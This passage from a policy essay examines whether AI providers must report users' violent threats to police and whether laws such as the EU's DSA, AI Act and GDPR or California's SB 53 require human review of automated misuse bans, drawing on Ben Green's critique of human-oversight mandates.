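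Altman argued in 2025 that conversations with an AI deserve protection similar to those with a doctor or lawyer, though he made an exception for serious threats. OpenAI applied a version of this principle to self-harm in August 2025, when it said it was not referring such cases to the police, because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT.

People who fear a police visit may also stop talking about violent thoughts altogether. Justice William Clark, dissenting in *Tarasoff*, argued that a duty to warn would deter patients from seeking treatment and so increase violence. Griffin Edwards found some evidence for this in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), which compared US states over time and estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised homicides by about 5%. The figure is uncertain because states that adopted such laws may have differed in other ways. It also concerns therapy,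 which is more likely than a chatbot to help a violent person. Still, someone who switches from ChatGPT to a model on their own computer no longer sees ChatGPT's suggestions to seek help.

A legal duty to report threats could make these problems worse. If a company can lose a lawsuit for failing to report but not for reporting too much, its lawyers will probably advise it to report almost everything. If the duty applies only to threats the company knows about, the company has a reason to look less carefully. A better law might protect reasonable decisions and require companies to publish how many referrals turned out to be mistaken, as far as the police can tell.

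### Which laws require a report

US federal communications privacy law allows, but does not require, the providers it covers to disclose messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. How far the law covers chatbots is not settled. If it does cover them, a company that dropped imminence entirely from its criteria for referrals might have trouble relying on this exception.

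The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to imposing a duty to report. Under Article 18, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. This sounds like a lower bar than OpenAI's. But hosting services are those that store information for their users, and it is unclear whether a chatbot with a saved conversation history counts.

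California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a general deadline of 72 hours.

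Neither law would have required a report about Van Rootselaar. For misuse by customers, California's definition requires actual harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in a particular way, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The attack in Tumbler Ridge killed eight people and injured 27, and nobody has alleged that ChatGPT contributed in such a way. New York's definitions are very similar. These laws could apply to a weapons case that the monitor missed, but they leave companies to decide how to handle ordinary flags, bans and threats of violence.

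### Which laws require a human decision

Three European rules deal with the role of people in automated decisions. They differ in how much misuse monitoring they cover.

| Rule | Start date | Does it cover misuse monitoring? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 14 | December 2027 for most listed uses | Generally not |
| DSA, Article 20 | February 2024 | Only on services that share users' content with the public |
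| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | May 2018 | Possibly, for automatic bans with serious effects |

Article 14 of the AI Act is the most detailed of the three. Developers must design "high-risk" systems so that people can understand their limits, spot malfunctions, override their output and stop them. The people overseeing these systems must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. These requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

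A provider's misuse monitor is not on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 generally does not apply to it. The article could apply to software that police use to assess whether someone OpenAI has referred to them is likely to commit a crime. Even there, awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since expert radiologists often followed wrong advice in the earlier experiment.

Article 20 of the DSA gives users of online platforms a right to complain when a platform removes their content or suspends their account. The platform can fully automate the first decision, but qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not make that decision solely by automated means. If the article covered all of Anthropic's appeals, the company would need people involved in hundreds of thousands of decisions every six months.

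It probably covers far fewer, because it applies to online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot does not do that. Anthropic states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the DSA. Someone Anthropic banned over a private conversation may therefore have no right under this article to have a person consider their complaint.

Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies whether or not anything was public, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, but it must then let the person get human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

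Blocking a single reply is very unlikely to count as a significant effect under Article 22 of the GDPR, but closing the account of someone whose business runs on the model might. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam applied the article to Uber drivers who had lost their accounts over suspected fraud, and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. A provider could face the same criticism if its reviewers approved every ban in a few seconds. Misuse bans differ somewhat, because the drivers lost their source of income and most chatbot users would lose a convenience.

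### Does requiring a person make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies public policy and technology, argues that laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggested to him people mostly cannot do. He argues that requiring oversight therefore gives a false sense of security and makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. When something goes wrong, the employee who approved the decision tends to get the blame, rather than those who bought or built the system.

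Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and show evidence that its staff can oversee it in the way the policy assumes. The public could then review and reject the agency's proposal.

His criticism fits routine bans well. If reviewers uphold almost every ban because they lack the time or knowledge to disagree, a company can truthfully say that people checked its decisions, and users will trust the system more than they should. The criticism fits Tumbler Ridge less well, because the reviewers there did not simply defer to a machine. By the Journal's account, some wanted to go further than their managers did, so the dispute was about who had authority to decide and by what rule.

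One reply is that catching errors is only one of a human reviewer's roles. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists others, such as taking responsibility for a decision, explaining it and treating the person affected with dignity. A user who loses an account may reasonably want someone to listen, even if the software is more accurate on average. But a company that claims its reviewers also make the system more accurate would have to show that separately.

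In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) argues for arrangements that treat overseers as fallible, for instance by having several people decide together and by holding them to account. For a police referral, a provider could have two reviewers judge the case independently and send disagreements to a panel that includes a behavioural expert. This would be practical for a few referrals a day, but not for 63,000 bans a day.

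A provider would also find it harder than a government agency to take Green's first option and do without the algorithm. A court can go back to having judges set bail without a risk score, but no staff could read the messages of 1.2 billion people, so the alternative to a flawed monitor may be no monitor. Green's test is still useful for individual powers, such as issuing permanent bans that reviewers barely check.

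To apply that test, outsiders would need figures on how reviewers perform. The DSA requires the services it covers to publish some of these, including estimates of the error rate of automated moderation and the number of decisions reversed after complaints. For police referrals, outsiders would also need the provider to publish how often reviewers disagreed, how often managers overruled them, and what the police found.
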